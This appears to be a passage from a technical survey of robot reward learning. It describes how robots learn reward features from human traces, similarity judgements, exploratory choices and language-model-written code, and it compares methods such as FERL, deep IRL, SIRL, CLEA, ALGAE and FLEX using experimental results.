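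In the offline version, a designer or user can build the reward before the robot starts work. They teach each feature with its own set of traces, then give a few full demonstrations. The program fits a linear reward to the demonstrations with the maximum entropy model, estimating the expected feature counts from the best trajectories under the current weights. A reward with three taught features has only three weights, so Bobu and colleagues used three demonstrations to fit them.

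The offline version has no signal like a low β to trigger a request for traces, so if the designer forgets a feature, the robot has to detect the omission later, from corrections.

### Six features on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues first tested what an expert, someone familiar with the algorithm, could teach a seven-jointed JACO arm. The expert recorded 20 traces for each of four features and 40 for each of two harder ones, and the program trained networks on random subsets of these traces. The input was the 27 coordinates of the arm's joints and two objects in most of the tests, and the nine numbers describing the hand's orientation in the test of the cup's tilt.

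| Feature | What it measures | How well the network learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Height of the hand above the table | Well from only 4 traces |
| Laptop | Horizontal closeness to the laptop, zero beyond 0.3 m | Well from only 4 traces |
| Cup | How far the cup is from upright | Well, but needed more traces |
| Moved laptop | The same as "laptop", but tested with the laptop in a new position | Much worse when the input also included the hand's orientation |
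| Personal space | Closeness to the person, reaching three times as far in front as to the side | Much worse when the input also included the hand's orientation |
| Between objects | Closeness to two objects and, less strongly, to the line between them | General shape only |

They compared each network with the true feature at 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many far from any trace. The errors were much smaller than those of an untrained network (p < 0.0001). With more traces, the errors generally fell and the choice of traces mattered less.

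Moving the laptop is the most important test for reward learning, because it shows whether the network learned distance from the laptop or memorised a spot on the table. Traces, like demonstrations, need varied scenes, so the expert recorded them with the laptop in several places.

### The comparison with deep IRL

To test whether taught features improve the reward, Bobu and colleagues gave the robot one relevant feature and one distractor, the cup's tilt, and withheld a second relevant feature. In the first task, the robot had the height above the table but lacked the distance to the laptop. The second task reversed these two, and in the third, the robot had the height but lacked the person's personal space. The true reward penalised the relevant supplied feature and the withheld one equally.

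The competing method was deep maximum entropy IRL. Its network received the 27 coordinates, and a final layer combined the network's output with the known features. Both methods added one learned quantity to the same known features and differed mainly in the data they learned it from. FERL used up to ten traces and a push, while deep IRL used up to ten full demonstrations that the researchers had designed to be informative. Each demonstration contained about twice as many states as a trace.

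FERL did better on all three measures:

- Its reward was closer to the true one at the 10,000 test states, however many traces or demonstrations the two methods received (p < 0.0001). FERL's error fell with more data, while deep IRL's showed no consistent improvement.
- Paths planned with FERL's reward earned more true reward, over 100 random pairs of start and goal points (p = 0.0001).
- The best paths under the true reward were more probable under FERL's reward than under deep IRL's.

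Deep IRL learned roughly where the laptop or the person was, but not how to balance avoiding them against staying close to the table.

The advantage was much larger in the reward than in the robot's behaviour. The published test statistics imply that, after accounting for the task and the amount of data, the choice of method explains about 36% of the remaining variation in reward error but only about 2% of that in behaviour. Many of the random routes probably never came near the laptop or the person, so even a crude reward produced a good path.

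The comparison was also less favorable to deep IRL than the state counts suggest. An expert who knew which feature was missing devoted every trace to it, whereas a demonstration has to convey the whole task. The method is meant to focus teaching in this way, but the result therefore applies to a teacher who can identify the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that more demonstrations might remove deep IRL's disadvantage, though providing them would take the person more work.

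They then tested the offline version with true rewards that depended on one, two or three features. In the three-feature task, FERL received up to 30 traces and three demonstrations, or about 1,100 states, while deep IRL received up to 30 demonstrations, or about 1,900 states. When only the height above the table mattered, deep IRL eventually learned a good reward too. With two or three features, FERL's reward was more accurate. Its paths were not significantly better across the three tasks combined, but they were when the researchers excluded the easiest one.

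A linear reward over up to ten random features, computed by untrained networks, did no better than deep IRL on any of these tasks. Having only a few weights to learn is evidently not enough without the right features.

### Twelve novices with a mouse

The COVID pandemic prevented Bobu and colleagues from inviting people to use the real arm, so 12 volunteers dragged a simulated one with a mouse. All had a technical background, 11 were men, and they were aged 18 to 30. They watched an instruction video, practised on one feature and saw what the network had learned from their traces. They then gave ten traces for each of three features (table, laptop and personal space) without feedback.

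The novices' features were far better than those of untrained networks (p < 0.0001). Their errors were larger than those of features the researchers taught in the same simulator, but not significantly so (p = 0.096). With only 12 novices, the lack of a significant difference does not show that their features were as good as the researchers'.

When Bobu and colleagues replaced the single withheld feature with one taught by a novice, the learned reward was more accurate than deep IRL's (p < 0.0001), even though deep IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. But when they built the whole reward from novice features, FERL had no reliable advantage. In both tests, an expert had supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights, so the problem lay in the features. The known feature in the first test was exact and accounted for half of the true reward, while every part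 of the reward in the second test contained some novice's errors.

Bobu and colleagues blame the simulator, since distances in three dimensions are hard to judge on a flat screen, and they point out that deep IRL had better data. Several participants said they knew what they wanted to show but found it frustrating to do with a mouse. However, the researchers had used the same simulator to teach features about as accurate as those from the real arm. Good traces are therefore possible with this interface, and practice must matter too. Participants who taught all three features better than average were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results (p = 0.001). A robot could perhaps use a teacher's confidence to decide whether to keep a new feature.

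*Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2024) repeated the table, laptop and personal-space tests with a UR5e arm and a virtual copy of it that the teacher sees through a headset and moves by hand. Traces from the headset and the real arm led to similar errors. The headset did better on average for the laptop because it displayed a translucent column above the laptop to show where to start. Virtual traces are also safer, since a trace has to begin in a state that the person wants the robot to avoid. But the researchers gave all the traces themselves, so it is unknown whether a headset would have improved the novices' rewards.

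### Why traces might help

Bobu and colleagues suggest three reasons for FERL's advantage. Traces let a robot learn what matters separately from how much it matters, while with demonstrations it has to learn both at once. Traces also cover bad states, such as those directly above the laptop, which a good demonstration avoids. Finally, traces rank the individual states along a movement, whereas a demonstration provides information only about the total reward of a whole path.

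The experiments changed all three together, so they cannot show how much each contributes. Coverage of bad states is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some of the demonstrations for deep IRL started above the laptop. The learner could infer from those demonstrations that leaving was part of a good path, but not that each step away was an improvement.

### Inputs that move together

When a person pulls a robot's hand away from a laptop, the robot's wrist and elbow move too. A network trained on only ten traces can easily learn a feature that depends on the elbow's position instead of the hand's. Bobu and colleagues found that this kind of error was the main obstacle to using richer inputs. A complete description of the arm and the two objects has 97 numbers, many of which can be computed from the others. They reduced it to 36, and even then had to train on either the 27 position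 numbers or the nine orientation numbers to get their best results. With just the nine coordinates of the hand and the two objects, the network learned the fine structure of the "between objects" feature, which it had missed with all 27 position numbers.

Each of these cuts relies on someone knowing what the feature depends on, which is a milder form of designing the feature by hand. To automate the choice, the program can briefly train one network on positions and another on orientation, using half of the traces, and keep the inputs whose network better predicts the other half. This picked the right inputs about 85% of the time. It greatly reduced the average error for the moved laptop and personal space, but the wrong choices made the results more variable.

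Another way to narrow the inputs is to ask the person. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) taught a robot nine spatial features, such as whether one object is near, above or in front of another. The program asked whether the feature concerned a single object, whether it depended on absolute or relative positions, and whether size mattered, then dropped the inputs that the answers ruled out. This sped up learning for all nine features.

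The same work extends feature teaching to camera data, which FERL could not handle. The person labels scenes in a simulator, where every object's exact position and size are known, and a small network learns the feature from these few numbers. That network then labels 80,000 simulated scenes, and a larger network uses these to learn to compute the feature from point clouds, the sets of surface points that a depth camera records. With 500 human labels, about ten minutes' work for an expert, the larger network classified at least 80% of test scenes correctly for most features. A network that learned directly from the human-labelled point clouds did no better than chance on six of the nine features. However, the researchers simulated all the human answers, and the labels were yes-or-no judgements rather than traces.

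*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose which inputs the reward network should rely on. Given the instruction "stay away from the laptop", the language model marks the positions of the hand and the laptop as relevant and everything else as irrelevant. The program then adds random noise to each irrelevant input in turn and penalises the reward network if its output changes. This worked better than deleting the irrelevant inputs, because the language model sometimes marks a useful input as irrelevant, and the penalty still lets the network use it to some extent. The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that used the same instructions without marking the inputs.

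Hwang and colleagues apply this penalty to demonstrations. It could in principle also stop a network trained on traces from using the elbow, but it would not help if the laptop never moved, because the network could still ignore the laptop's position.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), a direct successor to FERL, addresses this problem by letting the person rearrange the scene. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until she finds the motion acceptable. If she slides the laptop out from under the arm, the improvement cannot be due to the elbow, which moved as before, or to a cup that stayed where it was.

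Ngui and colleagues tested this with a cup next to the laptop, where only the laptop mattered. Traces made by moving the robot led away from both objects, and all four networks they tried gave high values to the area where the laptop and cup had originally stood, without learning that the feature concerned the laptop. When the traces instead came from moving the laptop, one network learned nearly the right feature, but FERL's own network still could not connect the feature to the laptop.

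The successful network receives a separate description of each object, including the hand's position relative to it and their distance apart. Moving the laptop 10 centimetres to the left changes the network's input in the same way as moving the hand 10 centimetres to the right, so both kinds of trace can teach the same feature. The network scores each object using the same weights, and its output depends mostly on the highest score. FERL had to construct the distance from hand to laptop from raw coordinates, but this network receives it as an input, so it mainly has to learn which object matters and how close is too close. Two more flexible networks, which also receive the objects' positions relative to each other, responded to the laptop but made the area around it too wide.

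The new networks also receive labels such as "open", "fragile" or "hot" for each object. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. FERL's input does not record whether the cup is open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. The two more flexible networks learned almost perfectly that a closed cup can go anywhere. But someone had to enter the labels by hand, so this result depends on the added labels as well as on the teaching. The researchers gave all the traces themselves and have not yet tried the method with other people.

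### Features with flat regions

Bobu and colleagues expected people to find discontinuous features, such as a limit that the robot must not cross, cumbersome to teach. The ordering loss may explain why. Suppose a cup must not tilt past 45 degrees, and a trace passes through three states beyond the limit and then two within it. The true values are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so only six of the ten pairs of states differ in value. The loss still pushes the other four pairs apart, so the network learns a slope instead of two flat regions separated by a step.

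A person can correct this if she can indicate that nothing changes. In the test with the open and closed cups, Ngui and colleagues added "no preference" traces, along which the network should keep its output constant. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) instead show a person two states and ask in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the stove. She can also answer that they are equally good, for example because the stove is off in both. The program then learns an adjusted version of the feature that depends on the rest of the state, such as the stove's heat. But with randomly chosen questions, the network did not fully learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off, because too few questions covered that case.

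### People's own preferences

In the FERL study, the experimenters chose the features and explained them to the participants. In ordinary use, a person has to notice what bothers her and work out how to demonstrate it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people can do this.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues ran an in-person study in which 12 people aged 22 to 65 taught a robot their own preferences about carrying sharp utensils near a person and passing a stove. Each participant judged the results, since nobody else knew the right answer. They rated the adjusted features significantly higher than the original distances, and the ratings improved over roughly the first 50 questions. Half of the participants had roughly the same view of how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, while the other six had five different views, so a designer who taught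 the robot one standard feature would have satisfied only about half of them.

But the program had already supplied distance to the person and distance to the stove. The participants adapted these features to their own tastes, which is easier than teaching a missing one. No study described here has asked people without technical training to identify a missing feature themselves and teach it from the raw state.

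Feature traces may not suit some preferences, and Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example. To record a trace, a person has to know which movements make the robot's behaviour steadily more comfortable. She may not know this, even if she can easily tell when two motions feel alike.

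## Learning a feature space from similarity judgements and exploration

In *SIRL* (similarity-based implicit representation learning), Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) train a network on people's judgements of which motions are alike. The network learns an embedding, a short list of numbers that describes each behaviour, and these numbers serve as the features of a reward. People never have to name a feature themselves.

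### Which two are most alike?

The program shows three trajectories and asks which two are most similar. People find this easier than judging two trajectories on their own, which would require a threshold for "similar". A network φ computes the embedding of each trajectory ξ, and the distance between two trajectories is

d(ξ₁, ξ₂) = ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖²

If the person pairs P₁ with P₂ and leaves out N, the triplet loss is

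L = max(0, d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α) + max(0, d(P₂, P₁) − d(P₂, N) + α)

The loss is zero once the chosen two are closer to each other than either is to N, by at least the margin α.

Suppose a robot carries a mug past a laptop. Path A passes 4 decimetres to the left of it, path B passes 4 decimetres to the right, and path C passes only 1 decimetre to the left. The person pairs A with B, because both keep clear of the laptop. With a margin of 1, three possible one-number embeddings compare as follows:

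| Embedding | A | B | C | d(A, B) | d(A, C) | d(B, C) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | −4 | 4 | −1 | 64 | 9 | 25 | 56 + 40 = 96 |
| Same value for every path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Distance from the laptop | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Sideways position accurately describes the paths, but it puts A closer to C than to B. Without the margin, the network could reduce the loss to zero by giving every path the same value. A self-supervised embedding that has to reconstruct each path could not represent A and B identically, because they are different movements.

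After this training, the program freezes the embedding and learns a reward on top of it from a person's choices between pairs of trajectories. For another task or person, it can reuse the embedding and relearn only the reward.

### A thousand simulated answers

Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL on a small grid and on a simulated Jaco arm. Each arm trajectory has 21 states of 97 numbers each, or 2,037 in all, which the network compresses into six. Four features determined the true rewards: height above the table, the cup's tilt, distance to the laptop and closeness to a person.

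The experiments compared SIRL with four other embeddings. One came from a variational autoencoder, a self-supervised network that compresses and reconstructs trajectories. Two came from networks trained on preferences, one on those of a single simulated person who weighed all features equally and the other on those of 10 or 50 people with different rewards. The last came from an untrained network with random weights.

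With 1,000 answers, SIRL's embedding predicted the four true features best in both environments. Rewards learned on top of it also predicted new preferences best. The autoencoder did about as well as the other alternatives on the grid but much worse on the arm, where many of the 2,037 inputs are correlated. Starting SIRL from the autoencoder's weights helped on the grid but hurt on the arm.

The untrained network often beat the networks trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that those networks had learned features that merely correlated with the training rewards, and that a wrong bias does more harm than having no bias. With only 100 answers, SIRL did no better on the arm than the untrained network.

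The simulated person always paired the two trajectories that were closest in the four true features. This is the kind of judgement the triplet loss assumes, so the simulation could not show what happens when people judge similarity differently.

### Ten people and two features

For the user study, Bobu and colleagues reduced the task to two features, height above the table and distance to the laptop. They described both to the ten participants, most of whom had a technical background. Each participant answered 100 similarity questions, and the program trained one embedding on all 1,000 answers. The researchers then gave each participant a scenario. In one, for example, there was smoke in the kitchen and the mug was empty, so the robot should stay high above the table and close to the laptop. Participants answered 100 preference questions for their scenario. The program used 70 of the answers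 to learn a reward and the other 30 to test it.

The embedding was about twice as good as an untrained one at predicting the two features (p < 0.0001). Rewards learned on top of it also predicted preferences better (p = 0.025). To test whether the embedding would work for a new person, the researchers left out each participant's similarity answers in turn and trained on those of the other nine. The results were almost the same, and still better than with the untrained network (p = 0.043).

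However, the improvement was much smaller than in simulation, and the study did not compare the method with a self-supervised embedding. The flat screen was part of the problem, because some participants judged the same trajectories differently from different viewpoints. Others struggled to weigh one feature against the other. If path A matches B in height and C in distance from the laptop, a person must decide which feature matters more to say whether A is more similar to B or C, and that decision might change with the context.

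Psychologists have long known about this difficulty. As *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts, Amos Tversky showed in 1977 that similarity judgements depend on context and are asymmetric, so that A can resemble B more than B resembles A. SIRL's distance, however, is the same in both directions. Robert Nosofsky found in 1986 that distances can match human judgements very well if each dimension's weight depends on the context, but SIRL learns a single set of distances for all contexts. Researchers can also tell people what to attend to. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025), participants were told to focus on what the people in three video clips were doing, then chose the odd clip out. Such instructions make answers more consistent, but researchers must already know roughly which features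 matter.

### Learning from what people try out

Answering hundreds of similarity questions doesn't improve a person's own robot until much later. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (CLEA; Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) instead takes its training data from people customising a robot, which they already want to do.

Twenty-five people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that finds objects around a room. The signals had to show whether Kuri was idle, was searching, was carrying the object, or had found it but needed help. Each signal combined a video on the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement, which participants chose from a database of 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements. They could scroll through up to 100 options at a time and try any of them on the real robot.

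The program divides each set of options into those the person tried and those she ignored. It then forms triplets of two options from one group and one from the other, and trains an embedding with the same two-sided triplet loss as SIRL. Participants tried an average of 73 options each, at about 9 seconds per option. Choosing a favourite from three options in a separate part of the interface took 27 seconds per choice.

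Someone who tries five out of 100 options provides 23,275 triplets, but most of these rest on the assumption that two ignored options are alike. That assumption may be wrong, since the person could have ignored a barking dog and a flashing map for different reasons. Other people's choices can correct the error, because someone who likes maps will try several of them and ignore the dog.

To test the embeddings, Dennler and colleagues had 42 new people rank sets of five behaviours. They combined CLEA with an autoencoder (AE) or a variational autoencoder (VAE) and compared the results with those networks alone and with large pretrained video and sound models. The table shows how well a linear reward over eight learned features pointed towards each person's favourite behaviour, averaged over the course of 100 pairwise comparisons. A perfect score is 1.

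| Features | Video | Sound | Head movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.127 | 0.267 | 0.051 |
| AE | 0.024 | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| VAE | 0.269 | 0.234 | 0.207 |
| CLEA | 0.012 | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| CLEA + AE | 0.315 | 0.260 | 0.079 |
| CLEA + VAE | 0.196 | 0.438 | 0.009 |

A different version of CLEA came first in each column, and each of the three versions did badly or lost to a plain VAE in at least one column. Across five embedding sizes and the three kinds of signal, some version of CLEA won 13 of 15 comparisons, but CLEA without an autoencoder won only one. A designer therefore has to test which combination suits the data. Dennler and colleagues explain that reconstruction can be harmful for head movements because an autoencoder places fear and excitement close together. The two involve very similar joint positions, but people interpret them very differently.

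With 128 features and a neural-network reward, CLEA plus an autoencoder predicted about 97% of choices between videos, 94% between sounds and 97% between head movements. Learning each person's reward directly from the raw signals gave 94%, 90% and 57%. But for head movements an untrained network did about as well as CLEA, so the high score there is little evidence that the embedding learned anything from people's exploration.

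CLEA depends on people being curious. Dennler and colleagues expect less useful data from users who already know a robot well and have settled on what they like. CLEA also needs a summary of each robot behavior that people can understand at a glance, such as a single video frame, which would be harder to provide for a four-legged robot's gait.

Once it has an embedding, the robot still has to find the behaviours that a particular person prefers. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most informative questions compare behaviours that score equally under the current reward estimate. As the estimate improves, these behaviours increasingly have a reward near zero, so the person sees no progress. Searching close to the person's earlier favourites gives better behaviours, but they can be too alike to rank reliably. The paper's method samples many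 candidates around the favourites, groups them into clusters in the embedding and shows the centre of each cluster. Participants who taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a social robot to make gestures preferred this method to the alternatives. It works only if distance in the embedding matches the differences that people notice, which similarity training aims to achieve.

### Teaching features that have names

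When a person can name the feature, direct labels are simpler. In the work on perceptual concepts described earlier, a person labels simulated scenes as examples or counterexamples of a feature such as "above". A small network trained on those labels then labels the camera data used to train a larger network. The choice of scenes matters a great deal because, for seven of the nine features, random scenes contained only about 8 examples for every 100 counterexamples. Bobu and colleagues therefore mixed random scenes with scenes where the small network's output was uncertain and with slightly altered copies of scenes from the rarer class. An expert could label 100 scenes in two minutes, compared with ten minutes to arrange 100 by hand.

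The small network tolerated label error rates of roughly 1–10%, but these errors were random, and real people's errors may not be. When the program used the finished features to choose where to put an object, more than half of the placements were correct for most features. For some features learned directly from point clouds, the share of correct placements barely reached 10%. A real Franka arm also found good positions for objects it had never seen, though it sometimes knocked them into each other because the feature doesn't account for collisions.

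Calibrated features are the adjusted versions of listed features described earlier. A network computes each new value φ′ from the listed feature and the rest of the state, so it can make up for a missing combination of features. For the speeding driver, an adjusted version of "fast" could be 1 for speeding on an empty road, 2/3 for driving slowly and 0 for speeding near police. The reward 3φ′ − 2 then gives her values of 1, 0 and −2.

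Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared this method with networks that learned context from preferences alone. Both received 100 simulated answers for each feature that depended on context, then five preferences for each new reward. In a task where only the stove's heat mattered, rewards based on the calibrated feature ordered 80% of test pairs correctly, compared with 65% for the best alternative. The smallest lead was 79% to 75%, in a task where all three features depended on context. In the tasks where only one feature depended on context, the person had told the program which one it was, while the competing networks had to learn this.

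In the 12-person study described earlier, the average rating for the unadjusted features was 12.3 on a scale from 4 to 28. It rose to 19.4 after 25 questions, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. Some preferences would have been hard to guess. For example, one participant wanted the hand to stay further from the stove when the stove was hotter, except when the hand held a spatula.

### Effort, names and sharing

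| Method | What the person does | Reported effort | Can the features be named? | Does it serve other people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL | Picks the two most similar of three behaviours | 1,000 answers, shared by ten people | No | Yes, when everyone considers the same two features |
| CLEA | Tries out behaviours | About 73 trials each by 25 people, at 9 seconds per trial | No, but examples help | Yes, in a test with 42 new people |
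| Perceptual concepts | Labels scenes | 500 labels per feature, about 10 minutes for an expert | Yes | Not tested with people |
| Calibrated features | Says which of two states better respects a feature | 100 questions per feature, 8–10 minutes | Yes | Partly, since about half of the participants agreed |

The individual numbers in a SIRL or CLEA embedding have no fixed meaning because the triplet loss depends only on distances, which stay the same when the whole embedding is rotated. An embedding whose two numbers are "height" and "laptop distance" fits the answers as well as a rotated one in which each number mixes both. A linear reward can adapt to either version, but in the mixed one, a person who wants to change only the laptop's weight has no single weight to adjust. Dennler and colleagues suggest explaining such embeddings by example. CLEA's embedding placed other maps near a picture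 of a map, whereas the autoencoders' embeddings placed pictures with a similar square layout near it.

Sharing an embedding spreads the work over many people, so each new user only has to teach a reward. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) also trains one shared network, because a single user's labels are too few and too noisy. But that network learns by predicting how the state changes from one step to the next, without human labels, so its training doesn't indicate which features people care about.

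### When similarity answers cannot reveal a feature

If the mug is upright in all three behaviours, its tilt adds nothing to the distance between any two of them, so the person's answer cannot depend on it. If the mug is upright in every behaviour the program shows, no number of answers will provide information about tilt. The frozen embedding may then respond to tilt arbitrarily or hardly at all, and a person who later objects to spilled coffee may be unable to teach the robot to keep the mug upright.

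As with demonstrations, even a feature that varies can stay hidden if it always changes together with another, for example if every path that avoids the laptop also keeps the mug upright. Calibrated features have a similar problem. In Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' experiments, the stove, laptop and person never moved, so the network could have learned a region of the table instead of a distance, and the tests would not have revealed the mistake.

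A large difference in one feature can also hide a smaller difference in another. Suppose paths A and B differ only in height, by 3 units, and A and C differ only in tilt, by 1 unit. The squared distances are 9 for A and B, 1 for A and C, and 10 for B and C, so the person pairs A with C. She would give the same answer if she did not care about tilt. To test for tilt, the program has to show three behaviours that are nearly equal in everything else.

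Bobu and colleagues suggest choosing later questions based on what the embedding has already learned. One way would be to show people triplets of behaviours that the embedding represents as equal but that differ in the raw state. If people consistently single out one of the three, the embedding is missing something. Merker and colleagues' rule for choosing informative questions would not find these triplets, because it uses only features already on the list.

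Even well-chosen triplets don't help if the feature is a quantity that wasn't recorded. Bobu and colleagues mention a favourite mug that the robot should carry low in case it slips. If the recording does not identify the mug, two trajectories with identical recordings can lead to different answers, and the network can only fit the difference as noise.

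## Adding features through language and code

A person can identify a missing feature directly by telling a robot "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", whereas hundreds of similarity judgements could only indicate it indirectly. The robot still needs a function that computes the feature from the raw state, and a language model can write one. IRL then sets the feature's weight from demonstrations, as before.

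Code suits features that other methods express badly. The time gap to a patrol car is distance divided by speed, which takes one line of code but is awkward to express with conjunctions and impossible with polynomials. A feature that measures closeness to the laptop only within 40 centimetres also takes one line, max(0, 0.4 − distance). Unlike an embedding, the code is readable by people.

### Explaining the difference between two paths

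Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, introduced ALGAE, a method that starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal, and repeats five steps:

1. It fits the weights of the current features to the demonstrations with the maximum entropy model.
2. It computes the best trajectory under that reward.
3. It compares this trajectory with a demonstration, and stops if the two are close enough.
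4. Otherwise, it gives both trajectories to a language model, along with descriptions of the task and the scene, and asks for the one feature that best explains what the demonstration did better.
5. It asks the language model for code that computes this feature, adds the feature to the list and returns to step 1.

The language model is given the trajectory from step 2 instead of the learned weights because it can interpret a path that crosses a laptop more easily than a list of numbers. In the speeding example, a learner that only has the feature "fast" might produce a car that never speeds, while the demonstrated car speeds until a patrol car appears. Comparing the two, the language model should be able to name "speeding near police". If the feature list also lacks a police detector, the code can compute one from the vehicles' recorded positions and types. ALGAE can therefore supply both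 missing combinations of features and unlisted features.

Language models also help when the laptop stands in the same place in every demonstration, the case where neural rewards went wrong. The paths are still ambiguous, but a language model is much more likely to propose the laptop as the relevant feature, because people often worry about coffee near laptops and rarely about coffee near a bare patch of table.

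Peng and colleagues tested this by moving the relevant object after training. The first three tasks in the table take place on a small grid. In the other four, a simulated JACO arm carries a cup of coffee. A score of 1 means the best possible trajectory under the true reward, and 0 means the worst.

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model lists all features at once | Language model also sets the weights | Reward learned from the raw state | Random trajectory |
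|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Lava | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Water | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Cup orientation | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance to person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Rewards learned from the raw state were hardly better than choosing a trajectory at random. The two methods that relied on the language model's general knowledge instead of contrasting the paths tended to include many irrelevant features. ALGAE's lead is largest for the laptop and disappears for the distance to the person. Its score for height above the table is also surprisingly low for a feature that is little more than one coordinate of the hand. The code can hardly be the problem there, so the language model may have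 named the wrong feature, or IRL may have fitted a poor weight. The averages come from only three random seeds, with standard errors of up to 0.15.

On a real Spot robot, a legged machine with an arm, ALGAE learned from three demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot had to keep a dripping rag away from a textbook. ALGAE outperformed rewards written entirely by the language model by a wider margin than in simulation, because a cluttered room has more irrelevant objects that the model can include in its reward. Peng and colleagues restricted the robot to safe poses in case it had learned the wrong reward.

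To decide in step 3 whether two trajectories are close enough, the experiments compared their true features, which a real robot does not have. Peng and colleagues suggest asking the person instead. A robot could also use a check such as the rationality estimate β.

### ADD, GENERALIZE and MASK

ALGAE can only make the list longer. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026) presents FLEX, which takes a correction in the person's own words and can make three kinds of edit:

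- **ADD.** The language model decides whether the current features already cover the correction. If they don't, it names one new feature and writes its code.
- **GENERALIZE.** The model infers the reason for the correction and broadens any feature that is too narrow for it. "Distance to laptop" might become "distance to electronic objects".
- **MASK.** The model decides for each feature whether the task still needs it. The researchers found that asking about one feature at a time gave more consistent answers than asking about the whole list.

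FLEX applies the edits in this order, so a newly added feature can be broadened at once and MASK sees every feature in its final form. The paper illustrates them with a robot arm that carries coffee while the objects on the table change:

| Stage | Objects | Correction | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bowl | "Go near the bowl" | ADD closeness to the bowl |
| 2 | Bowl and laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | ADD avoidance of the laptop |
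| 3 | Bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | MASK the bowl |
| 4 | Phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None |
| 5 | Phone, no laptop | "Don't spill on my phone too" | GENERALIZE from the laptop to electronic objects |

The first correction is a mistake because the person wrongly believes the bowl matters. At stage 4, the robot avoids the phone only because the laptop is in the same place, and nobody can see the problem until the laptop is gone.

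GENERALIZE depends on labels that the researchers attached to each object. The laptop is labelled "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone is labelled "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". The language model has to pick "electronic" over "metal", although both objects have both labels. Its code then looks up every object labelled "electronic", so it doesn't protect a device that nobody has labelled.

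The prompts also contain much of the answer. They include a sample function for the distance to a book, which averages how far the hand comes inside a 0.4-metre margin around each book. To write the laptop feature, the model has to do little more than replace the book with a laptop.

If the model copies the division, adding a distant object can weaken the robot's protection of a nearby one. Suppose the hand is 0.1 metres from a laptop, the only electronic object on the table, so the feature is 0.3. If someone puts a phone at the far end of the table, the feature drops to 0.15, and with the same weight the robot protects the laptop half as strongly. Someone who reads the code can find and correct this quickly.

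### Seven mismatches

The FLEX experiments tested whether all three edits are necessary, using a 9-by-9 grid and seven scenarios that each need a different combination of edits. In the kitchen version, the robot has to avoid hot appliances, a fridge is irrelevant, and the correction is always "Don't burn yourself on the stove". In the scenario that needs all three edits, the feature list starts with only the goal and the fridge, so FLEX has to add the stove, broaden it to all heat sources and remove the fridge. After the edits, IRL learned the weights from simulated demonstrations. One competing method asked for an exhaustive list of features and then masked it, and another asked the language model to rewrite the whole list in one go.

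| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Exhaustive list, then mask | Rewrite in one go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| GENERALIZE | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| MASK | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| ADD and GENERALIZE | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| ADD and MASK | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| MASK and GENERALIZE | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

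The scores use the same 0-to-1 scale as ALGAE's. ALGAE does well when the only fault is an irrelevant feature, because IRL can give the fridge feature a weight near zero. IRL can't fix a feature that is too narrow by changing its weight, since no weight on the stove feature makes the robot avoid the kettle.

ALGAE scores 0.59 when the list needs both ADD and MASK, but 0.95 when it needs only MASK. This gap is unexpected, because adding the stove should leave ALGAE with the goal, the stove and the fridge, the same list it has in the MASK scenario. The lack of a MASK edit cannot explain the difference, so ALGAE probably added a wrong feature, or none, in some of the runs.

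In separate tests with 105 trials per edit, FLEX's ADD edit was wrong in 8.6% of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about 17% of corrections would produce at least one wrong edit, and only about 39% of sequences of five corrections would have no errors. FLEX's rewards were much better than this suggests, so many of the errors must do little harm, or later corrections must repair them.

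### Five corrections in a row

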